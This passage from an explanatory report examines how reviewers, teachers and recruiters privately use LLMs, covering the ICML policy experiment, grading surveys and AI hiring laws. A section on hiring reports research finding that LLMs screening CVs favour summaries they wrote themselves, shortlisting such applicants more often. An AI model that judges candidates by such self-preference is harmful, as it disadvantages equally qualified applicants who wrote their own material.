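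Across all groups, reviewers who used LLMs most often did so to polish their own text (74%), understand the paper (67%) and look for related work (38%). The permissive policy allowed all three uses, and the conservative policy forbade them. Many reviewers who broke the ban may have used LLMs only in ways the permissive policy allowed. They still broke an agreement with authors who had asked for something stricter, but that is a different offence from having an LLM judge the paper.

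Kim and colleagues asked LLM users whether any of their use might have been inappropriate, and 527 wrote an answer. Those who thought it might have been inappropriate often blamed workload and lack of time. Some described "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load" and said they had relied on LLMs more than they intended. Others weren't sure where the boundary was, which is a more convincing explanation under the permissive policy than under a ban on all LLM use. One respondent admitted that an LLM may have influenced them to change their final judgement, and another no longer felt that the review was completely their own.

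These answers are limited evidence of why reviewers broke the rules at ICML. The question covered "this or other review cycles", so some respondents may have been describing another conference. People also tend to give sympathetic reasons for breaking rules. Workload is still a plausible cause, but the survey didn't test whether reviewers with more papers broke the rules more often.

The rules did deter many reviewers from using LLMs. Of 609 reviewers who explained why they hadn't used one, 62% said they were complying with the policy. Reviewers also said they wanted to reach an independent judgement (22%), distrusted LLMs for reviewing (22%) or saw no need for one (12%). Some gave more than one reason.

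### Why LLM use could still affect scores

The experiment compared two policies, and many reviewers used LLMs under both, so it doesn't show that LLMs have no effect on the scores reviewers give. Kim and colleagues caution that their results describe the effects of assigning a policy, not of any particular use of LLMs.

Pangram checked 500 reviews from each group of randomized reviewers and rated 48.2% human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The policy therefore changed the rating of only about 13 reviews in every 100. Under either policy, about 35 would have been rated human-written and 52 AI-generated or mixed. If reviews containing LLM text tend to give different scores, only those 13 in every 100 can make the two groups' average scores differ.

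If LLM help raised the score in each of the 13 reviews by half a point, the average over all 100 reviews would rise by only about 0.064 points. Kim and colleagues' data can't rule that out, because their interval for the difference runs from −0.067 to 0.071.

Dividing by the change in LLM use undoes this dilution:

effect of LLM use on a score = (difference in scores between the policies) ÷ (difference in LLM use between the policies)

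Dividing the difference in scores (0.002) by the difference in LLM use (0.128) gives an estimated effect of about 0.02 points. Dividing both ends of the interval by 0.128 gives a range from −0.52 to 0.55. LLM use could therefore have raised or lowered a reviewer's score by about half a point on the six-point scale without the experiment detecting it. Statisticians use this method, called instrumental-variable estimation, when some people in an experiment don't follow their instructions. Kim and colleagues didn't publish such an estimate, so this one was calculated for this report.

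Half a point could matter to a paper near the borderline. A paper's average rises by an eighth of a point if one of four reviewers scores it half a point higher, and by half a point if all four do. Half a point is about two thirds of the standard deviation of average scores across papers.

Reviews under the permissive policy were also 199 characters longer on average. If the whole increase came from the 13 reviews in 100 that the policy changed, each of those grew by about 1,550 characters, or more than 40% of the length of a typical review. A small average increase can therefore result from a large change in a minority of reviews.

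Dilution may also explain an apparent conflict with the survey, in which 57% of LLM users said that using one had made them more confident in their evaluations. The experiment found no difference in confidence, but dividing the interval for that result by 0.128 allows for a change of about half a point on the five-point scale. The reviewers may have been right about the effect or overestimated it.

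The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The policy affected scores only by changing whether a review contained LLM text that Pangram could detect. This is doubtful, because a chatbot's explanation of a paper could change a reviewer's opinion without leaving any trace in the wording.
- No reviewer used an LLM because of the ban who would otherwise have done without. A few people may be that contrary, but probably not many.
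- Pangram made the same kinds of mistakes under both policies, and the change it measured is close to the real one. If it rated many polished reviews human-written, the real change in LLM use could be larger and the possible effect on scores smaller.
- The 1,000 reviews in the Pangram sample were typical of the reviews in the comparison of scores.

Even if all these hold, the result applies only to flexible reviewers who used an LLM only when the rules allowed it. Reviewers who would use one under any rule, such as those the markers caught, contribute nothing to the estimate, because the policy didn't change what they did.

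The size of the change in LLM use matters most, and sampling error alone puts it anywhere from about 7 to 19 percentage points. The survey suggests a much larger change, from 22.5% of reviewers under the ban to 91.5% under the permissive policy.

| Assumed change in LLM use | Range of possible effects on a score |
|---|---|
| 6.7 points (low end for Pangram) | −1.00 to 1.06 |
| 12.8 points (Pangram's estimate) | −0.52 to 0.55 |
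| 18.9 points (high end for Pangram) | −0.35 to 0.38 |
| 69 points (the survey) | −0.10 to 0.10 |

The survey's 69-point difference is probably too high to use in interpreting the experiment, which would rule out all but small effects if the figure were right. Most reviewers under the permissive policy had asked to use LLMs, while the experiment included only flexible reviewers, and those under the ban had more reason to deny using LLMs. The survey also counted any use, even a single question about an unfamiliar term, which is unlikely to change a score.

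Comparing papers gives a narrower range because there are almost 17,000 of them. The same calculation, using the 15.2-point difference Pangram found between papers under the two policies, puts the effect between about −0.15 and 0.34 points, which would make an increase of half a point unlikely. But the two groups of papers also had different kinds of reviewers. People who insisted on the permissive policy could review the papers that stayed under it but not the ones switched to the ban. If they are more generous or harsher than other reviewers for reasons unrelated to LLMs, the estimate will be wrong.

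## Grading: chat logs, surveys and student complaints

Grading has no equivalent of the ICML experiment. Lecturers send their comments to individual students, so researchers have no large public collection to run a detector on. The evidence comes from one company's chat logs, a few surveys and some cases that students discovered by accident.

### Conversations with Claude

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on anyone's honesty. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a report on how university educators use it. Anthropic doesn't ask users for their occupation, so it had to infer who was an educator. It started with conversations from Free and Pro accounts that had higher-education email addresses, then used an automated tool to keep those about tasks specific to educators, such as writing a syllabus or grading an assignment. About 1.5% passed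 this filter, leaving roughly 74,000 conversations out of what must have been about five million. They came from 11 days in late May and early June, according to *Research, curriculum and grading*, a WBHM public-radio story about the study.

Most of these conversations (57%) were about developing curricula, and another 13% were about academic research. Assessing students accounted for 7%, or about 5,200 conversations. Anthropic also estimated how often users handed a whole task to Claude, which it calls automation, instead of working through it together. It classed 48.9% of the grading conversations as automation, compared with 22.6% of those about teaching and classroom instruction. Only managing finances and fundraising had a higher rate, at 65%. (The full name of the grading category is "Maintaining student records and evaluating academic performance", so some of the 48.9% may be record-keeping.)

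Anthropic called the grading figure concerning, though it sells the product and had little commercial reason to say so. It also surveyed 22 faculty members at Northeastern University in Boston, all early adopters of AI, and they rated grading as the task AI did worst. One had tried having an LLM grade papers and found the results "simply not good enough for me". These 22 were a separate group from the Claude users in the logs, who may have had a higher opinion of its grading, so the findings don't show that lecturers hand over the task they trust AI with least.

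The 7% is a share of conversations, not of lecturers who grade with Claude or of essays it grades. One lecturer might paste 40 essays into a single conversation, while another starts a new conversation for each. WBHM reports that Anthropic didn't release the number of professors in the data. The timing also matters, because the conversations date from late May and early June, when the academic year ends at many universities. Drew Bent, one of the researchers, told WBHM that October could have looked different.

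Some of the "educators" may also have been students, who have university email addresses too. A student who pastes in an essay and a marking scheme and asks for a grade looks much like a lecturer doing the same. The study also missed lecturers who used a personal email address or a different chatbot, as someone hiding their AI use might well do.

The logs don't show what lecturers did after the conversation ended. They may have copied Claude's mark, compared it with their own or ignored it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how far Claude's answers influenced final grades. The logs also don't show whether students knew that their lecturer had used Claude. Free and Pro are plans for individuals, so the universities probably neither supplied nor monitored these accounts. A lecturer can still tell the class about using a personal account.

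Anthropic doesn't appear to have repeated the study. In July 2026 it launched a version of Claude for American school teachers, and it plans to evaluate the tool's effects on teachers' wellbeing and practice in Detroit's public schools. The evaluation could reveal more about grading, but only among teachers who use an official tool and know researchers are studying it.

### How many teachers say they grade with AI

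Surveys, unlike the chat logs, can estimate how many teachers use AI for grading. They consistently find that fewer teachers use it for grading than for preparing lessons, so an overall figure for "teachers using AI" is a poor guide to how many grade with it.

*The AI Challenge* (2026), from Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities, is the most detailed survey of university staff. In late 2025, 1,057 faculty members were asked whether they ever used generative AI for a range of tasks. For grading student work, 2% said "a lot", 9% "a little" and 88% "no". For giving feedback on papers and projects, 5% said "a lot" and 14% "a little".

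School teachers report somewhat similar rates. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) surveyed more than 2,000 American public school teachers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked lower secondary teachers in many countries about AI in its 2024 teaching survey. About a third had used AI in the past year, and 26% of those had used it to assess or grade students.

| Survey | Respondents | Grade with AI | Prepare lessons with AI |
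|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University and AAC&U, late 2025 | US university faculty | 11% ever | 43% ever (lectures and presentations) |
| Gallup, April 2025 | US public school teachers | 16% at least monthly | 37% at least monthly |
| OECD, 2024 | Lower secondary teachers in many countries | about 9% in the past year | about 21% in the past year (lesson plans) |

The OECD percentages in the table are rough conversions from shares of AI users to shares of all teachers. They also don't show the large differences between countries. In a later commentary, the OECD reported that in six countries, including Türkiye, South Africa and Viet Nam, at least half of the teachers who use AI mark schoolwork with it. In Uzbekistan the share is 85%. The OECD's definition of AI includes older technology as well as chatbots, so some of these teachers may have used only software that scores short answers.

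The 11% figure for American faculty is uncertain. Watson and Rainie (2026) warn in their full report on the Elon survey that the sample was non-scientific and that the results don't generalize. The sample also included few of the people with the most marking to do. Only 2% of respondents usually taught classes of more than 100 students, and the list of job titles doesn't include teaching assistants.

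Answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the survey asked whether AI had changed the quality of their grading and feedback, 60% of respondents said they didn't use it for either. Another 39% chose an answer about its effect, most often that not much had changed. Yet at most 30% had said they used AI for grading or feedback, even if nobody did both. Some non-users probably chose "not much change", and other respondents may have used AI to write a marking scheme without counting that as grading.

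Fear of disapproval has probably lowered the 11%, as in the surveys of reviewers. When respondents were asked about a faculty member who uses AI to grade essays, 71% called it cheating and only 10% called it legitimate, whereas 46% considered AI-made lecture slides legitimate.

Hall (2026), in *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*, cites this 11% and Anthropic's 7% as evidence that AI grading "remains limited". *The Chronicle of Higher Education* published her report, and Watermark, which sells software to universities, paid for it. The survey offers some support for her conclusion, but Anthropic's figure offers none because it measures the share of conversations about grading, not the share of professors who grade with Claude. Even if every professor did, grading could account for only 7% of their conversations if they also used Claude constantly to plan courses.

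### Whether they tell students

None of these grading figures separates teachers who told their students about using AI from those who didn't, and no large survey appears to have measured this. The nearest evidence is Jisc's *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025), which describes conversations with 462 teaching staff at British colleges and universities. Some used AI to mark right-or-wrong answers, draft feedback or check work against grading criteria, and a few were trying it on whole assignments. Jisc, which provides digital services to these institutions, found that many staff made their own AI use visible to students. Its examples are about teaching, such as workshops on writing prompts, so these staff may have been less open about marking.

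College staff often told Jisc that they relied on free tools or personal accounts because their colleges had few licences. Some may not have been hiding this use, even though their employers couldn't see it.

Many American school teachers have been given no rules about grading with AI. In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Ash and Senseman report on a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers in early 2026. For grading and feedback, 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal. Among those who had, 36% said it encouraged AI use, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged it, and 10% said it discouraged it. So only about 4% of all the teachers had been discouraged from grading with AI. For most of the others, it remains unclear whether students and parents know about any AI use.

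Students would probably care more about AI grading than about AI lesson plans. In an earlier Gallup survey of school students, 51% thought teachers should be allowed to use AI for tasks like planning lessons and 20% disagreed. For grading, 39% were in favour and 31% against.

### Cases that came out by accident

The best-known student complaint was about lecture notes. In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a senior at Northeastern University, found an instruction to ChatGPT in the notes for her organizational behaviour class. The instruction was to "expand on all areas. Be more detailed and specific", according to The Star's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it* (2025), which reprints a *New York Times* article. She made a formal complaint and asked for her tuition fees back. The professor later admitted to using several AI tools and acknowledged the need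 for transparency, Fortune (2025) reported. The complaint is good evidence of undisclosed AI use in teaching materials, but not of how he graded.

A case at Southern New Hampshire University did involve grading. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, reproduces part of the *Times* article about it. In autumn 2024 a student named Marie got an A for a three-page anthropology essay. Her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT in the space for comments. It included the grading rubric the professor wanted the chatbot to apply and a request for "really nice feedback". Marie concluded that the professor hadn't read her essay. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the professor could have read the essay, decided on an A and still asked ChatGPT to write the comments.

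Another case became known only because the grader talked to a reporter. In Nolan (2025), *'It's just bots talking to bots'*, an anonymous teaching assistant described having 70 to 90 papers to grade while studying full time and working. The assistant gave ChatGPT the rubric and an example of a good paper, then reviewed and edited its output. When tired, the assistant used ChatGPT "so I don't read through 90 papers", and felt bad about it afterwards. ChatGPT gave a high grade to one paper that the assistant thought was obviously written by AI.

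A handful of cases like these can't show how common the practice is. The number that become public depends on two things:

public cases = AI-graded assignments × chance that any one of them becomes public

We can't estimate the number of AI-graded essays from the number of public cases, because nobody knows the chance that any one essay will be exposed. One public case could come from 1,000 AI-graded essays with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure, or from a million with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance is probably very small, because the grader has to leave in something incriminating, the student has to recognize it and complain, and a journalist has to take an interest.

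The chance of getting caught also varies with the type of work. Stapleton's professor gave his notes to a whole class, where any student could have spotted the instruction. Comments on an essay usually go to one student, who may not read them closely after getting an A. The teaching assistant's students had even less to find, since the assistant edited ChatGPT's output before they saw it. As with ICML's hidden markers, the people who get caught are mostly careless and may not be typical.

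### What the rules require

In England, the exams regulator Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark in regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels. The rule doesn't cover university degrees. Ofqual published this position in 2024 and explored the reasons for it in a January 2026 working paper. Williamson explains in *Principles of AI use in marking* that the regulations require human judgement. LLMs may also give the same answer different marks on different occasions, and even experts can't fully explain how they arrive at a mark.

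Williamson argues that AI marking could be acceptable in high-stakes exams with the right safeguards, but that each qualification would need its own evidence. Agreement with human markers wouldn't be enough, because an AI might reach similar marks by responding to irrelevant features of the answers. She leaves open how much human involvement would be needed, which is the hardest part of any human-oversight rule to define or enforce.

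The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main British exam boards, has more specific instructions for teachers who mark coursework. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) lets each school or college decide whether its teachers may use AI to help with marking. If they may, a human assessor must still review all the work "in its entirety" and decide the mark regardless of what the AI suggests.

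The same guidance requires students who use AI as a source to name the tool, give the date, explain how they used it and hand in a copy of the questions and answers. JCQ's instructions on marking with AI include nothing similar for teachers.

Hall describes guidance that the University of Georgia in the United States updated in January 2026. Instructors may use AI to develop rubrics and for some high-level grading if they don't enter information about particular students. They must review any grading done by AI and get students' consent before using public AI tools. The consent requirement is unusual because it makes instructors tell students about the AI use.

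### What would reveal a teacher's private use

Each of these rules would need evidence that schools, exam boards and universities don't normally have.

| Rule | How a grader could break it in private | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual: AI can't be the sole means of deciding a mark | Copy a chatbot's mark without assessing the answer | The chatbot's mark, and proof that nobody assessed the answer |
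| JCQ: a person must review all the work and decide the mark | Skim the coursework and accept the chatbot's mark | The chatbot's mark, and a record of what the teacher read |
| University of Georgia: no public AI tools without student consent | Paste an essay into a personal chatbot account | The chat history, and the lack of a consent record |

Georgia's consent rule is the easiest to apply once the chat is available, because the chat proves the violation. Under the other two rules, the chat would be legal if the teacher had also read the work and reached a decision. But a personal account's history belongs to the teacher, and a university's network records wouldn't cover a laptop at home. An exam board whose examiners mark on screen could log how long each answer stayed open. That might expose an examiner who spent four seconds on an essay, but not one who left it open while a chatbot marked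 a copy.

Second marking, the most obvious check, tests whether the marks agree, so it can expose a chatbot only if the chatbot marks differently from a person. Hall describes two small comparisons in which the chatbot and human marks were mostly similar. Cameron Blevins, a historian at the University of Colorado Denver, gave a custom AI tool three old essays and found that its grades and comments were usually similar to his own. At New York University, Panagiotis Ipeirotis had three LLMs grade oral exams by 36 students. He and a teaching assistant also graded the exams, and they mostly agreed with the LLMs' result. If such agreement is typical, a second marker will usually approve the chatbot's mark.

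A chatbot that marks somewhat worse than a person would still be hard to notice, because human markers disagree too. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between two human markers' scores for the same essay has a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the gap between a chatbot and a human has one of 6. A department wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of essays it must mark twice is roughly

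n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² ÷ [ln(6² ÷ 5²)]² ≈ 90.

The 1.64 and 0.84 come from the chosen 5% and 80%. The second marker would have to re-mark about 90 essays from the same lecturer, as many as the anonymous teaching assistant had in total. Even then, the department would learn only that this lecturer's marks were less consistent than most, which inexperience or fatigue could equally explain.

The comments may be better evidence of AI grading than the marks. Rob Anthony, who teaches at Hult International Business School, told Nolan that he had seen automated grading in which every student got essentially the same feedback. A second marker who read the whole batch might notice the repetition, but it wouldn't prove AI use, because some lecturers reuse stock comments without AI.

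A teacher who follows JCQ's rule can still be influenced by the chatbot's mark, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Jason Gulya, an English professor at Berkeley College, told Hall that "if I go in and I see an 89, I can't unsee it". Ron Martinez, who teaches at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, reduces the risk by marking first and then asking an LLM to apply the same criteria. He told Nolan that this had led him to adjust some grades, usually upwards, including one for a quiet student whom he thought he had marked unfairly. He also favours telling students at the start of a course how he uses AI. But the final mark would not show whether a teacher consulted the chatbot before reading the essay, after reading it or instead of reading it.

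If both markers privately used the same chatbot, their marks would probably agree more closely than two people's usually do, and the department would take that as a sign of reliable marking. An official AI check could fail in the same way. Williamson writes that Ofqual is particularly supportive of work on AI for quality assurance, which can include software that checks marks given by people. Such software might catch a tired examiner's mistake, but it would probably not flag a mark the examiner had copied from a similar model.

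## Hiring: manager surveys and audits of disclosure laws

An employer's official hiring tool may be a product, supplied under contract by a vendor, that scores every application and usually keeps a record of the scores. If a recruiter at the same firm pastes 30 CVs into a personal ChatGPT account and asks which five people to interview, the employer has no record of it. Most surveys of AI in hiring don't separate these two uses.

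### What recruiters say about chatbots

No academic or official survey appears to have measured how many recruiters paste CVs into a chatbot. The closest evidence from a professional body is a survey of 327 HR professionals in 30 countries by the European Association for People Management's AI working group. CIPD, the British professional body for HR, published an article on the results in 2026. In 43% of HR departments, individuals were experimenting with AI informally, without structure, policy or backing. Only 19% of respondents described AI as integrated into their workflows, and 66% said their organization had no clear guidelines for using it in HR.

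The 43% covers every kind of HR work, so the share of departments where someone screens applicants this way could be much smaller. Informal use also isn't necessarily secret. The article calls it "sanctioned improvisation" because employers allow it but don't manage it. On the other hand, most respondents were heads of HR, who may not know what their junior recruiters do.

SHRM, the main American professional body for HR, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals and found that 39% worked in HR functions that had adopted AI. That figure measures adoption by organizations, so a recruiter who privately uses ChatGPT at a firm with no AI plans would probably fall into the other 61%.

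The remaining surveys come from companies that sell hiring or job-search services. HireVue, which makes interviewing software, polled more than 4,000 HR leaders and employees worldwide in 2025. HCAMag's *Use of AI tools in hiring surges among HR leaders globally* reports that 61% used ChatGPT and 35% used AI to screen CVs. Many people probably did both, but the figures can't establish that. If both percentages are shares of the same group, they add up to 96%, so it's possible that nobody used ChatGPT for screening. The Independent's *Recruiters admit to using AI robots for job interviews* (2026) reports that 83% of 500 recruiters polled by CV-Library, a British job board, used AI to speed up hiring "in some capacity", which could mean anything from a purchased interviewing system to help with a job advert.

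Only one of these polls deals with disclosure. In 2026, Resume Genius, which sells CV-writing tools, asked hiring managers whether their employer tells applicants about AI use. Of those managers, 35% said always, 26% said sometimes, 20% said their employer doesn't disclose it, and 19% said their employer doesn't use AI. So among employers that use AI, about 57% don't always tell applicants. But managers who were thinking of the company's official software may have left out their own chatbot use. The same poll found that nearly nine in ten hiring managers use AI at some stage of recruitment, more than the 81% whose employers use it. Some of the difference could come from managers using AI on their own, or it could come from careless answers.

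Recruiters also have the same reasons to under-report as the employees in the Melbourne study.

### Which uses New York City's law covers

New York City has the best-studied law on disclosing AI in hiring. The city has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", and under the definitions in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the city's later rule, a tool must meet three conditions. It must use machine learning, AI or a similar technique. It must produce a simplified output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. And the employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which means doing at least one of these things:

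- relying on the output alone
- giving it more weight than any other single criterion
- using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

These conditions don't exclude general chatbots. Whether the law covers a recruiter's use of one depends on the request and on what the recruiter does with the answer:

| What the recruiter does | Does the law appear to cover it? |
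|---|---|
| Has a chatbot rank the applicants and interviews its top five without considering anything else | Yes |
| Chooses five people, then drops one because the chatbot ranked that person low | Yes |
| Gives the chatbot's ranking the same weight as experience and the cover letter | No |
| Has the chatbot summarize each CV, then decides unaided | Probably not, because a summary isn't a score, ranking or recommendation |
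| Has the chatbot suggest people who haven't applied | No |

Two recruiters could therefore type the same prompt, get the same ranking and have different legal duties. Only the recruiter knows how much weight they gave the ranking. The law leaves employers to work out whether they are using a covered tool, which they can't do if they don't know about the use.

### The bias audit and the notice

An employer that uses a covered tool needs an independent bias audit from within the past year and must publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

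impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, the employer selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.436 ÷ 0.517, or 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

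Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It doesn't require an employer with a poor result to take any specific action, though other discrimination laws still apply, according to a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the city's example, the employer selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90.

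Even a good audit of an employer's hiring software can mislead if a recruiter also uses a chatbot privately. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and the audited software passes 50 of each, its impact ratio is 1.00. The recruiter then pastes the 100 CVs that passed into a chatbot and invites the 30 men and 20 women it recommends. The ratio for the whole process is 20% ÷ 30%, or 0.67, but an audit of the software alone would still give 1.00. If the auditor counted interview invitations instead, they would wrongly attribute the disparity to the software.

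Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a covered tool, and say which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), they can do this in the job posting, by mail or email, or on their careers page. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A recruiter who decides to use a chatbot that same day can't have given ten days' notice, unless the employer had already posted a general notice that covered it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

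### What 391 employers posted

A few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs, in a study reported in *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

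The other employers may or may not have broken the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, which have different legal consequences:

| Why there is no audit or notice to find | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no covered tool | Lawful |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Lawful if it is right, a breach if it is wrong |
| It uses a covered tool but doesn't know about the law | Breach |
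| It uses a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Breach |
| It had an audit done but chose not to publish it | Breach |
| It sent the notice to applicants by email or post | Lawful as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Depends on whether the posting is "clear and conspicuous" |

The researchers call this situation null compliance. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not the ones that don't, because they don't know how many employers the law applies to. Private chatbot use adds an eighth possibility, that an employer may believe it uses no covered tool and be wrong because one of its recruiters does.

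When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

The 5% is a rough estimate for New York employers in general. The sample came mostly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, but the researchers added employers from a pilot study that had already found 14 with posted audits. That probably raised the rate. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

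The published audits also look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

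### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency reviewed bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. One posting can have several problems, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. The agency did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

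The agency relied mainly on complaints, many of which would never have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, operators misdirected 75% of them. Better call handling would help applicants who know that an employer used AI, but the city asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant can't give if a recruiter used a chatbot without telling anyone.

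Both reviews started from audits that companies had chosen to post, so neither could have found a recruiter's private use. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. A demonstration can show how a purchased product works, but to find private use, investigators would have to ask individual recruiters about their chatbots and get honest answers. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the agency, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff.

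### Colorado, California and the European Union

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law applies when a tool's output helps to "make, guide or assist" an important decision about someone (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. That should include a recruiter who gives a chatbot's ranking the same weight as an applicant's experience, a case New York's law doesn't cover.

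Colorado employers will have to announce their use of a covered tool in advance, though a prominent public notice is enough. They must also explain the tool's role to anyone they reject. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the state's draft rules keep the January date, but the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise isn't binding and that the department hasn't defined those terms. The attorney general seems unlikely to pursue an occasional private query to a chatbot.

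California's new privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover much less. They apply only to businesses that have revenue of roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such data, and only when the technology makes the decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads the CVs as well as the chatbot's ranking would therefore be outside the rules. If the recruiter rejected the bottom half unread, the rules might apply, but probably nobody else would know. Separate California civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated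 systems that help with employment decisions. They also require employers to keep the related records for four years, which employers can't do if the records exist only in a recruiter's personal account.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems intended for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Employers that use these systems must provide human oversight and tell candidates about them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A recruiter can't avoid the Act just by using a personal account, because its exemption for personal use doesn't cover professional activity. It is less clear whether an ordinary chatbot counts as a hiring system, since the classification depends on the tool's intended purpose. However, anyone who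 turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose can take on the heavier duties of a provider, so an employer could arguably acquire those duties if a recruiter uses a chatbot to evaluate candidates.

The laws in Colorado and the EU, and in some cases those in New York and California, could apply to a recruiter's private use of a chatbot. But an employer can't tell applicants about that use if it doesn't know about it.

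### What an unseen screen could change

An applicant's chances may depend on which chatbot, if any, helped write the CV. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether LLMs prefer CVs they wrote. The researchers took 2,245 real CVs from before LLMs were in wide use, removed the opening summaries and had several LLMs write replacements based on the rest of each CV. An LLM then compared two summaries of the same person, one human-written and one its own, and chose the stronger. The researchers randomized the order and kept the LLM summaries within the usual length range of the human ones.

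The LLMs strongly preferred their own summaries. The researchers measured this as

self-preference = share of choices for its own summary − share of choices for the human one

and got values from 67% to 82% for the major models. Since the two shares add up to 100%, a self-preference of 82% means that an LLM picked its own summary 91% of the time, and 67% means that it did so about 84% of the time.

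LLMs may write better summaries. Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and by having 18 people judge samples without knowing who wrote them. The 67% to 82% preference remained after controlling for quality. Still, no list of features captures everything that makes a summary good, so some of the preference could reflect better summaries.

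They then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. If 10 in 100 applicants who wrote their own CVs were shortlisted, about 12 to 16 in 100 LLM users would be. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

Both the experiment and the simulation probably exaggerate the effect on a real shortlist. The LLMs compared only the summaries, which described the same person, and had to pick one. Real applicants differ in experience and qualifications, and those differences should often outweigh the style of an opening paragraph. The models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

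An employer that knows an LLM prefers its own CV summaries to human ones can reduce that preference. Telling the LLM to ignore who wrote a CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, cut the preference by 17% to 63%. A company could build such a fix into its official tool, but a recruiter using a private account probably wouldn't think to use one. New York's bias audit wouldn't detect the preference directly, because the auditor compares applicants by sex and race, not by how they wrote their CVs.

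DeepSeek-V3 clearly favored its own summaries over those by a Llama model and, to a lesser extent, those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference between their own summaries and those by other LLMs. A recruiter who privately switched chatbots could therefore get a different shortlist from the same applicants.

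## Grant panels: strict rules and little measurement

Unlike most job applications, a grant proposal contains a detailed plan for unpublished research. A reviewer who pastes the proposal into a public chatbot shares that plan with a company without the applicant's consent. Research funders therefore tend to have stricter AI rules than employers do, and they usually cite confidentiality as the reason.

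A few reviewers' opinions can decide who gets a large grant. Australia's Discovery Projects scheme, for example, offers up to A$500,000 a year for five years. At NIH, written critiques recently became more important. According to UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, the agency is clearing a backlog from the 2025 lapse in federal funding, and its panels were to discuss only 30% to 35% of applications, down from about half, until the October 2026 council round. Applications in the middle third could still be funded without discussion.

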